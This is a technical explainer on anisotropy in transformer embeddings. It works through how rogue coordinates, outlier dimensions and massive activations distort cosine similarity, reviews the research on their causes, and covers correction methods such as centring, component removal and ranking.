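Suppose a vector has 768 independent, normally distributed coordinates. 767 of them have mean 0 and variance 1, and one has mean 16 and standard deviation 2. That coordinate has only 4 of the 771 units of total variance, about half a percent. But in the dot product of two such vectors drawn at random, the product of their values in that coordinate has a variance of 2,064, while the other 767 products together have a variance of 767. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths, which offsets part of this effect because vectors with a larger value in that coordinate are also longer. The coordinate still accounts for about 60% of the variance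 in cosine similarity.

Euclidean distance behaves differently in this example because subtracting one vector from another cancels the mean. Deleting the same coordinate would leave an $r^2$ of about 0.98 for squared distances. BERT's last layer is similar. The Euclidean test removes the coordinates with the largest variance, and after one removal $r^2$ is 0.990, compared with 0.213 for cosine. In layer 11 the Euclidean $r^2$ is 0.434, so a coordinate in that layer affects distances through its variance alone.

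### A dominant coordinate that average cosine misses

Now let the unusual coordinate have a mean of zero. As before, 767 coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1. The last one is either 100 or −100, with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 100. The squared length of a vector is about $10{,}000+767=10{,}767$, and the cosine of two random vectors is about

$$\pm\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}767}\approx\pm0.93.$$

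Half the pairs have a cosine near 0.93 and half near −0.93, so the average cosine is zero and doesn't reveal the imbalance, as with the four vectors with unequal variances in the first section. Two vectors that are identical in the other 767 coordinates but have opposite signs in the large one have a cosine of about −0.86. The cosine is about 0.86 if they have the same sign in the large coordinate and are exact opposites in the other 767.

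Limiting the large coordinate to two values keeps the arithmetic simple. If it instead followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, it would be close to zero for some vectors, and the cosines would be less extreme. About half of the cosines would have an absolute value above 0.75, and about three quarters would have one above 0.5, but their average would still be zero.

The example also makes the usual significance threshold unreliable. With 768 coordinates, the standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ from the first section is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) treats any cosine more than three standard deviations from zero, or beyond ±0.108, as significant. With the coordinate of ±100, almost every random pair would count as significantly similar or dissimilar. *Axis Tour* (2024) states that this standard deviation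 holds only if no single coordinate dominates the dot product, and here one does.

A better null baseline uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For independent vectors with mean zero, the average squared dot product is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, where the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The average squared length is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$. If lengths don't vary too much,

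$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(x,y)]\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}=\frac1D,\qquad D=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

$D$ is the effective dimension, also called the participation ratio. As *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) explains, it equals $k$ when $k$ principal components have the same variance and the rest have none. The cosine between two randomly chosen vectors has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt D$, which is 0.036 when all 768 variances are equal. In the example, $D$ is 1.16 and the standard deviation is 0.93. Averaging the squared cosines instead of the cosines themselves would have revealed the problem.

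The vectors need to be centred before this calculation. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses the participation ratio to study how varied language models' answers are, and notes that the mean direction dominates the result without centring.

### IsoScore

*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of anisotropy that depends only on the covariance matrix. It runs from 0, when all the variance lies along one line, to 1, when the variance is equal in every direction. Its calculation is easiest to follow with the vectors $(10,1)$, $(10,-1)$, $(-10,1)$ and $(-10,-1)$ from the first section, where $d=2$.

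1. Rotate the vectors so that the axes are their principal components. In this example they already are.
2. List the variances along these axes. This gives $(100,1)$.
3. Rescale the list so that its length is $\sqrt d$. This gives $(1.414,\,0.014)$. A perfectly even space would give $(1,1)$.
4. Take the distance from $(1,1)$, which is 1.069, and divide it by the largest value it can have, $\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}=1.082$. The result, $\delta=0.988$, is the isotropy defect.
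5. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions, $k=\big(d-\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)\big)^2/d=1.02$.
6. Rescale this number to run from 0 to 1. The IsoScore is $(k-1)/(d-1)=0.02$.

The formula in step 5 looks arbitrary, but $k$ is exactly the effective dimension $D$. Let $S$ be the sum of the rescaled variances from step 3. Their squares add up to $d$, so the squared distance in step 4 is $2d-2S$, and $\delta^2(d-\sqrt d)=d-S$. The bracket in step 5 is therefore just $S$. Since $S=\sqrt d\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$, dividing $S^2$ by $d$ gives $D$. So

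$$\text{IsoScore}=\frac{D-1}{d-1}.$$

For the example with 768 coordinates, this is 0.0002. A study that reports both IsoScore and the participation ratio reports the same quantity twice.

IsoScore doesn't change when one adds the same vector to every embedding, multiplies all embeddings by the same number, or rotates the space. Rudman and colleagues checked these properties on simulated data. When they raised the mean of each of ten equal-variance coordinates from 0 to 20, IsoScore stayed at 1 while the average cosine rose from 0 to nearly 1. When they kept the mean at zero and increased one of the ten variances from 1 to 75, the average cosine stayed near 0 while IsoScore dropped to about 0.03, as calculated from the formula above. Standardization can change IsoScore because it rescales each coordinate separately.

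On Wikipedia text, Rudman and colleagues found scores below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). The later layers did not score significantly lower than the earlier ones. The later layers had looked more anisotropic by average cosine, but that measure may mostly have reflected the growth of the mean.

"IsoScore: Measuring the Uniformity of Embedding Space Utilization" argues that average cosine does not measure isotropy, because isotropy is a property of the covariance. This is fair as a definition, but cosine similarity also depends on the mean, which IsoScore can't detect. In the paper's first simulation, IsoScore is 1 even when almost any two vectors have a cosine above 0.99. A study therefore needs separate measures for the mean and the spread.

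Average cosine and IsoScore also behave differently in training experiments. In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned three BERT-type models with a penalty on average cosine. The penalty changed the mean vector, especially in one coordinate, but a variant of IsoScore for small samples was still only 0.004 to 0.007.

In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) trained nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models further on ten African languages, with a penalty on either cosine or low IsoScore. The cosine penalty lowered the average cosine in the final layer by between 0.18 and 0.69, but IsoScore changed by at most 0.011. The IsoScore penalty raised IsoScore by between 0.001 and 0.029, and the average cosine stayed within 0.065 of its value after the same training without a penalty. Meyer and Buys call the effect of each penalty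 on the other measure negligible, but the scale of IsoScore makes this hard to judge. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, a change of 0.003 is about 12 effective dimensions, which could be a lot if the layer has few to begin with.

IsoScore also comes out too low when there are few vectors. For $n$ normally distributed vectors with true effective dimension $D$, the estimate $D_n$ roughly satisfies $1/D_n\approx1/D+1/n$. Rudman and Eickhoff simulated vectors with 768 coordinates and a true score of 0.86, which corresponds to an effective dimension of about 666. A sample of 700 vectors would give an estimate of about 340, or half the true value. The bias hardly matters for a very anisotropic layer, because if the true effective dimension is 2, a sample of 700 gives almost exactly 2.

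### A rogue coordinate is not the same as a dominant principal component

Because rotation doesn't change IsoScore, it can't show whether the variance is concentrated in one coordinate. If we rotate the example with the ±100 coordinate so that the large direction becomes $(1,1,\dots,1)/\sqrt{768}$, all lengths, dot products and cosines stay the same, so cosine still depends almost entirely on one direction. But every coordinate now has the same variance, about 14. Deleting any single coordinate changes the cosines very little, so Timkey and van Schijndel's removal test would find nothing. Standardization wouldn't change the cosines either, since it would divide every coordinate by the same number.

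If one coordinate has a dominant share of the variance, so does the top principal component, because that component always has at least as much variance as any single coordinate. The converse does not always hold.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023), a study of models that match images with text, extends the definition of an outlier from coordinates to directions in general. If two coordinates both have unusually large values, so does the diagonal direction between them. Still, individual coordinates seem to have a special status in many models. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that coordinate 1512 of LLaMA-2-7B is an outlier in the attention output weights of all 32 layers. The same coordinate would be unlikely to recur in every layer if the choice of axes were arbitrary.

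Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured both kinds of anisotropy in 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average cosine | Top coordinate's share of variance | Effective dimension, as a share of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% | 11.9% |
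| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| BERT | 0.549 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% | 22.2% |

E5-large has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B, but no coordinate with a large share of the variance. Its vectors have a strong common mean and a fairly even spread. (The table doesn't show whether that mean is itself concentrated in a few coordinates, because a steady coordinate has little variance.)

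In Mistral-7B, the coordinate with the most variance holds only 3.2% of the total, yet the effective dimension is about 16 out of 4,096. With so few effective dimensions, the top principal component must hold at least 5% of the variance, so it must combine several coordinates. Checking coordinates one at a time would therefore understate how concentrated the variance is.

Parupudi compared cosine with measures less sensitive to extreme values, such as the correlation between the rank orders of two vectors' coordinates. Judged by similarity ratings and labels, the best alternative improved most on cosine in models with concentrated variance. Across all 19 models, the improvement had a correlation of 0.95 with the top coordinate's share of the variance and 0.94 with the top component's share, but only 0.69 with average cosine. GPT-2 is an extreme case in this set, and leaving it out lowers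 the 0.95 to 0.91.

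## Where large dimensions come from and whether the model uses them

One to three coordinates can determine which vectors look similar. Deleting them would fix this, but it is harmless only if they are noise. In experiments, some models make nearly the same predictions without their largest coordinates, while others stop working.

### Setting one coordinate to zero

Timkey and van Schijndel set a single coordinate to zero for every token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A prediction consists of a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They compared the original probabilities $P$ with the altered ones $Q$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

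$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The divergence is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. With two tokens and $P=(0.9,0.1)$, it is 0.0005 for $Q=(0.89,0.11)$ and 0.37 for $Q=(0.5,0.5)$. They averaged the divergence over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text for each coordinate in the last four layers of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Then they compared each coordinate's share of the total effect with its share of the average cosine.

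In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates account for 97% of the average cosine similarity, but their share of the effect on predictions is too small to see in the published plot. The mismatch is just as extreme in XLNet, where a single coordinate dominates cosine similarity. It is weaker in BERT, though it is hard to tell by how much because the paper shows these results as bars without numbers. Zeroing a rogue coordinate still often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

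The last step of the model shows how this can happen. In the simplest case, the score of token $t$ is $\sum_i h_i w_{t,i}$, where $h$ is the final vector and $w_t$ the token's unembedding vector. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and these stay the same if every score moves by the same amount. Zeroing coordinate $i$ lowers the score of token $t$ by $h_iw_{t,i}$, so only the differences between tokens matter. For small changes,

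$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,h_i^2\,\operatorname{Var}_t(w_{t,i}),$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability. Suppose a coordinate has the value 180, as in XLNet, but its unembedding entries have a standard deviation of only 0.0001. The divergence is then 0.00016. A coordinate with the value 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 0.005, about 30 times as much. Cosine similarity between final vectors depends on the 180 and ignores the unembedding entries.

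Timkey and van Schijndel also found that in each of the four models, the full stop, the first token of the input, or both had unusual values in the rogue coordinates. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the first tokens of two inputs have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while tokens in other positions average 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa. Two unrelated words can therefore look nearly identical by cosine similarity just because each begins a text.

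### Word frequency, task labels and default predictions

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that BERT relies heavily on two coordinates, 308 and 381, in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*. They identified these coordinates by their layer-normalization parameters, which are unusually large in layer after layer. After fine-tuning BERT on standard language tasks, they set these parameters to zero in all 12 layers, which changes 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. Accuracy at judging whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither fell from 84.5% to 58.4%. Removing two random coordinates did not change accuracy.

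This is compatible with Timkey and van Schijndel's results, since they changed one layer at a time and found the weakest mismatch in BERT. It also doesn't prove that BERT needs these coordinates. Puccetti and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) that a model recovers completely if it loses the coordinates before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning apparently builds on these coordinates when they are present but doesn't require them.

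In both BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the outlier values correlates with how often the token occurred in the training text. For coordinate 381, the correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6, where disabling the coordinate also does the most damage. For coordinate 308, the correlation is strong in the early layers, but disabling the coordinate hurts word prediction most in the final ones.

To test whether frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting parameters on different versions of the text. The first version had a separator token after every sentence. Its model developed one very influential coordinate, and disabling it lowered accuracy on the sentence-pair task from 79.6% to 66.9%. In the second version, they replaced many occurrences of frequent words with random rare words. Disabling that model's most influential outlier lowered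 accuracy by only 2.4 points, from 76.8% to 74.4%. This supports frequency as a cause, although the replacements also made the text less coherent. The third version had about a tenth as many separators as the first. Disabling its model's outlier lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%, whereas the drop should have been smaller than in the first model if these very frequent tokens drove the outlier. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with only one outlier depends on it more. They trained only one model per version, so the result could also be due to chance.

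In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then classified each text by whether its value on the coordinate with the largest variance was above or below a threshold, chosen on 500 training examples. Using this one coordinate instead of the full representation lowered GPT-2's average score only from 81.9% to 79.7%, and its score on film reviews from 91.8% to 91.7%. BERT's average dropped from 83.6% to 69.4% and RoBERTa's from 88.2% to 71.2%.

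So in a fine-tuned GPT-2, the largest coordinate contains most of the information needed for the task. Other coordinates may contain it too. In BERT, for example, the fifth-largest outlier alone came within 0.6% of the full model's score on one of the tasks. The result also concerns fine-tuned models. GPT-2's three largest outliers were present before fine-tuning, but that doesn't show what they represented then.

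In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight larger models without fine-tuning. They ranked all absolute values in the last layer over 50,000 passages and counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. The table shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly, and how many different tokens it predicted, before and after they set the outliers to zero.

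| Model | Outliers | Accuracy | Accuracy without outliers | Different tokens | Different tokens without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
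| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, the outliers push predictions toward very common tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers in Pythia-12B, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

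The push toward common tokens hardly depends on context. When Pythia-12B predicts "States", its outliers still raise the score of "the" by about 5, as much as when "the" is the right prediction. "States" scores highest because the other 5,084 coordinates together raise its score even more. The outliers act as a default that the rest of the vector must outweigh. They appeared in large numbers after about 3,000 training steps, but the model was already overpredicting common words at step 500, so something else must have caused this at first.

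OPT and Gemma perform almost as well without their outliers. The outliers have extreme values, but their contributions to the token scores sum to about zero, much as in the XLNet example above. StableLM doesn't fit either pattern, since it predicts far fewer different tokens without its outliers. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT tends to predict more frequent tokens without its outliers, the opposite of what happens in Pythia. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model or the definition of an outlier could explain the difference.

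### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found isolated values that are far larger. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the layer's median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, such values occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These massive activations appear suddenly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

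A rogue dimension, by contrast, affects cosines between tokens throughout the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates that are large on many tokens in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these coordinates had massive activations.

They then changed the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability of the correct token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Setting four values to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, but setting the same values to their averages over many texts left it at 5.47. The model's predictions therefore depend on these values being large but not on their varying, so they act as a bias, a constant added whatever the input.

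Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated this on many more models. They also included the special start token that most models see in training, which the earlier study had left out by default. These are some of the perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
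| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The values act as constants in all of these models, but only some models depend on them, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to tell in advance which ones do. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-2 extra trainable biases in its attention steps, and the model no longer developed massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that this remedy doesn't always work.

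*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the large values to how recent models apply normalization. Each attention or feedforward step receives a copy of the token's vector, rescaled to a fixed length, and adds its output to the original vector, which is not rescaled. One or two early steps add the large values, which persist until a late step adds similar values with the opposite sign.

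The rescaling makes the vectors nearly constant. In LLaMA2-7B, the two large values on the first token average 2,557 and −1,507, with a combined length of 2,968. The other 4,094 coordinates have a combined length of roughly 20, estimated from their median. After rescaling to length 64, the large values are 55 and −32 and everything else has a length of about 0.4, so the next step receives almost the same vector whatever the first token was.

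Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing the normalization, without making the model worse at predicting text. This suggests that the activations are a by-product of the model's design. The researchers attribute the initial jump to a feedforward step that multiplies two versions of its input together. But *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) reports similar jumps without this multiplication, and finds that normalization reduces but does not eliminate them.

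Because of massive activations, any two first tokens in LLaMA2-7B have a cosine similarity above 0.999. GPT-2 has massive activations only on the first token, which fits Timkey and van Schijndel's result for that position. The average cosine over all tokens hardly changes, because in texts of 128 tokens only one random pair in 16,384 consists of two first tokens, but the common mean changes much more. If one token in 128 has a spike of length 2,968, the spikes alone give the mean a length of 23, longer than an ordinary token's vector. Subtracting that mean would add a large shared component to the ordinary tokens, so researchers need to leave the spiking tokens out of the mean.

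### Rare tokens, the training loss and the optimizer

Massive activations don't explain why ordinary vectors share a mean. An older explanation starts from rare tokens. In training, a model adjusts its parameters to make the correct next token more probable. Let $h$ be the final vector, $e_i$ the unembedding vector of token $i$, and $p_i$ its predicted probability. One step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ adds

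$$\eta(1-p_i)\,h\ \text{ to the correct token's vector, and }\ -\eta\,p_i\,h\ \text{ to every other.}$$

Training moves the correct token's vector toward the final vector $h$ and all other tokens' vectors away from $h$. A rare token is almost never correct, so its vector keeps moving away from successive final vectors. Gao and colleagues argued in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (2019) that the vectors of rare tokens therefore drift in a common direction.

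This requires a direction that points away from all the final vectors at once. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, recount how the final layer normalization can provide one. It first produces a vector $z$ whose coordinates sum to zero, then multiplies each coordinate by a trained scale $g_i$ and adds a trained shift $b_i$. For $h_i=g_iz_i+b_i$ this gives

$$\sum_i\frac{h_i}{g_i}=\sum_i z_i+\sum_i\frac{b_i}{g_i}=\sum_i\frac{b_i}{g_i}.$$

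Every final vector has the same dot product with the vector with entries $1/g_i$. Unless this dot product is zero, all the final vectors lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and the embeddings of rare tokens can move to the other side.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out a gap in this account. The probabilities sum to 1, so the movements of all the token vectors in a step sum to zero. If the correct token's vector moves by $0.3h$ and two others move by $-0.2h$ and $-0.1h$, their mean stays the same. With plain gradient descent, the mean of the unembedding vectors therefore never changes.

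Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their steps. If the last token in the example is rare and its step becomes ten times as large, the movements sum to $0.3h-0.2h-h=-0.9h$, and the mean shifts away from $h$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with Coupled Adam, a variant that uses the same divisor for every token in the vocabulary. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam reduced the ratio of the mean's length to the average vector length from 0.82 to 0.03, and raised the correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings of word similarity from 0.05 to 0.57.

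The effect on prediction was small. Loss on new text fell from 3.03 to 2.97 in that model and from 2.131 to 2.129 in one with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens. With less training data, the larger models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam. The small effect is not very surprising, since adding the same vector to every unembedding vector adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax output. A large shared mean can therefore make cosine similarity between unembedding vectors useless without changing the model's predictions. In these models, however, the same table also supplies the input embeddings, where a shared vector can make a difference.

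These experiments concern the token table, so they do not directly explain the contextual embeddings inside the model. However, Adam may also explain why large values in those embeddings concentrate in single coordinates. Unlike gradient descent, Adam takes a step that depends on the choice of axes. For a gradient of $(5,0.1)$, Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, which puts it about 44 degrees away from the step gradient descent would take. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient is $(5,0)$, the two steps have the same direction.

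*S2D* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained with Adam develop strong outlier coordinates, while those trained with gradient descent have far weaker ones. In one study it cites, rotating the axes that Adam works in removed the outliers without changing performance. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares nine optimizers and also finds that Adam depends on the choice of axes inside an attention step. The same property makes Adam fast, and on the paper's main test problem, a version that shares one divisor across coordinates needed about eight times as many steps to fit the data.

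### The dispute over whether anisotropy is inherent

Rare tokens do not seem to be the whole cause, because models without them can also be anisotropic. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured average cosine in models that read text as characters or bytes. All of them had at least one layer with a clearly raised average cosine, and those that also predict characters or bytes seemed to have even higher values. Transformers for speech had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. (Transformers are models built from attention and feedforward steps, like most of those in the previous sections.) But among the image transformers, MiT looked isotropic and ViT had low values in every layer, so "inherent" in the title overstates the findings.

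Godey and colleagues propose that attention itself favours a shared mean. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first draws on the second. When the researchers added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer, a few tokens received more of the attention. As BERT models trained, their average query and average key moved along the same line, in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones.

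The algebra shows which part of this can matter. Write each query as the average query $\bar q$ plus a rest $q_i$, and each key as $\bar k$ plus $k_j$. The score is

$$(\bar q+q_i)\cdot(\bar k+k_j)=\bar q\cdot\bar k+q_i\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k_j+q_i\cdot k_j.$$

A softmax over the keys $j$ turns the scores into attention weights. The first two terms are the same for every key, so they cancel, and whether the two averages align doesn't affect the weights. The third term gives the same keys higher scores for every query. A model could therefore use a large average query to make all tokens attend to one place, such as the first token, and a shared mean in the inputs is one way to produce such a query.

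Machina and Mercer use the Pythia models, a family of language models in many sizes, to dispute the general claim. They measured the ratio of smallest to largest exponential sum from the section on narrow cones, which is 1 for a perfectly isotropic set of vectors. For the unembedding vectors of Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, the ratio was between 0.73 and 0.82, while the best earlier result was 0.52. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the average cosine of the final contextual embeddings was only 0.14.

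The two papers' titles contradict each other more than their results do. In the middle layers of the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, the average cosine similarity is high, and it drops sharply only in the last layer and the final normalization. Godey and colleagues focus mostly on inner layers, and Machina and Mercer mostly on the output. Pythia shows that a transformer's output can be nearly isotropic, but not that its earlier layers can be.

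Machina and Mercer suspect that large Pythia models are isotropic because they use separate tables for input and output tokens. Most of the other models they tested use one table for both. But the 70- and 160-million-parameter Pythia models also have separate tables and are among the least isotropic models tested. GPT-NeoX-20B, which has a similar design and separate tables, is also clearly less isotropic than the large Pythia models. So separate tables alone can't make a model isotropic. The large Pythia models also have small shifts $b$ in the final normalization, which keep the common component derived above small, but the small shifts may be a result of isotropy rather than its cause.

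### Dispersion and perplexity

Anisotropy might also matter for how well a model predicts text. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) define dispersion as 1 minus the average cosine between pairs of vectors. They computed the perplexity of 100,000 text segments, grouped them by perplexity, and measured the dispersion of the final-layer vectors in each group. Groups with lower perplexity had higher dispersion in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models.

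This comparison shows that, within the same model, vectors spread out more for texts that the model predicts well. It doesn't test whether models with more dispersion are better. The relation was absent in early layers and grew stronger in deeper ones. Machina and Mercer found no consistent link between isotropy and task performance during the training of the two larger Pythia models they followed. In the 70-million-parameter model, isotropy and performance declined together.

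Training experiments give better evidence for a causal link. Li and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes vectors apart, and perplexity improved. They also tracked 500 groups of similar contexts while a Llama model trained. Dispersion grew within the groups as well as between them, so the model was not just moving unrelated texts apart.

The default that Macocco and colleagues describe could explain the difference between easy and hard texts. If a constant part of the final vector favours common words, predicting a rarer word with high probability requires a large context-specific part. When no word is strongly predicted, that part can be small, leaving the vector close to the mean. Average cosine would then be higher for hard texts even if the context-specific parts pointed in equally varied directions. Measuring dispersion again after subtracting the mean vector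 would test this.

### What use by the model means for a measurement

Setting a coordinate to zero removes both its average and its variation between tokens, while setting it to its average removes only the variation. LLaMA2-7B breaks down when its massive activations are set to zero but is unaffected when they are set to their average. These activations are essential to the output but contain almost no information about which text the model is reading, so a comparison of texts can leave them out. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, the variation of the largest coordinate contains most of the information needed for the task, so leaving it out could discard what a researcher is looking for.

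A coordinate can also vary, matter to the output and still hide the information under study. Suppose one coordinate is 10 for common words and −10 for rare ones, while 100 others, each either 1 or −1, represent meaning. "Sofa" and its rarer synonym "settee" are identical in those 100, so their cosine is $(-100+100)/200=0$. "Sofa" and "Tuesday" are both common, and if their meaning coordinates are orthogonal, their cosine is $(100+0)/200=0.5$. The unrelated pair therefore has a higher cosine than the synonyms, even though the model may depend heavily on the frequency coordinate to predict words. Researchers have to remove or scale down that coordinate to study meaning, but keep it to study how the model chooses its next word.

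## Centring, standardization, component removal, ranking and whitening

To keep a shared mean or a few large dimensions from dominating a comparison, researchers subtract the mean, rescale or delete directions, or replace the values with their ranks. Two studies that both "correct for anisotropy" can therefore measure quite different things.

### The formulas

All the corrections except ranking need a reference sample of vectors, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Centring subtracts the mean:

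$$x'=x-\mu.$$

This leaves the covariance as it was.

Standardization also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

After standardization, every coordinate has variance 1. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) point out in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that the coordinates can still be correlated. If 100 standardized coordinates always rise and fall together, the direction they share has variance 100.

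Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, centre the vectors and then delete the top $D$ principal components $u_1,\dots,u_D$:

$$x'=(x-\mu)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(u_i\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,u_i.$$

Mu and Viswanath suggest deleting the strongest $D$ components, with $D$ about $d/100$ for vectors with $d$ coordinates. The variance along the deleted components drops to zero, and the rest of the vector doesn't change. Statisticians usually remove noise by deleting the weakest components, but the strongest ones in word2vec and GloVe largely reflect how frequent a word is. Mu and Viswanath deleted three components from word2vec and two from GloVe, then compared cosines with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. The correlation rose in 13 of the 14 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average over all 14. The largest gain was for GloVe on a set of rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0.

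Mu and Viswanath's printed algorithm differs slightly from the formula above. It centres the vector but then subtracts the projection of the *uncentred* vector, $u_i\cdot x$. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) gives the same version for contextual embeddings. This version leaves the constant $-(u_i\cdot\mu)\,u_i$ in every vector, which puts part of the shared mean back with the opposite sign. For the vectors $(12,7)$, $(8,3)$, $(11,4)$ and $(9,6)$ from the first section, the mean is $(10,5)$ and the top component runs along $(1,1)$. Deleting that component from the centred vectors turns the last two into $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, with a cosine of −1. The printed version turns them into $(-6.5,-8.5)$ and $(-8.5,-6.5)$, with a cosine of 0.97. The discrepancy hardly matters when the mean is nearly at right angles to the deleted components, but it matters a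 lot for a rogue dimension with both a large mean and a large variance.

Rank correlation replaces each coordinate by its rank within its own vector, so $(0.3,\,100,\,-2)$ becomes $(2,3,1)$. With ranks $r_i$ and $s_i$ for two vectors, and no ties,

$$\rho=\frac{12}{d(d^2-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Big(r_i-\frac{d+1}{2}\Big)\Big(s_i-\frac{d+1}{2}\Big).$$

A coordinate that is always the largest of 768 contributes 0.004 to the rank correlation, whether its value is 10 or 10,000. Ranking needs no reference sample, but it doesn't remove a shared mean. All four vectors with mean $(10,5)$ have the ranks $(2,1)$, so every pair has a rank correlation of 1.

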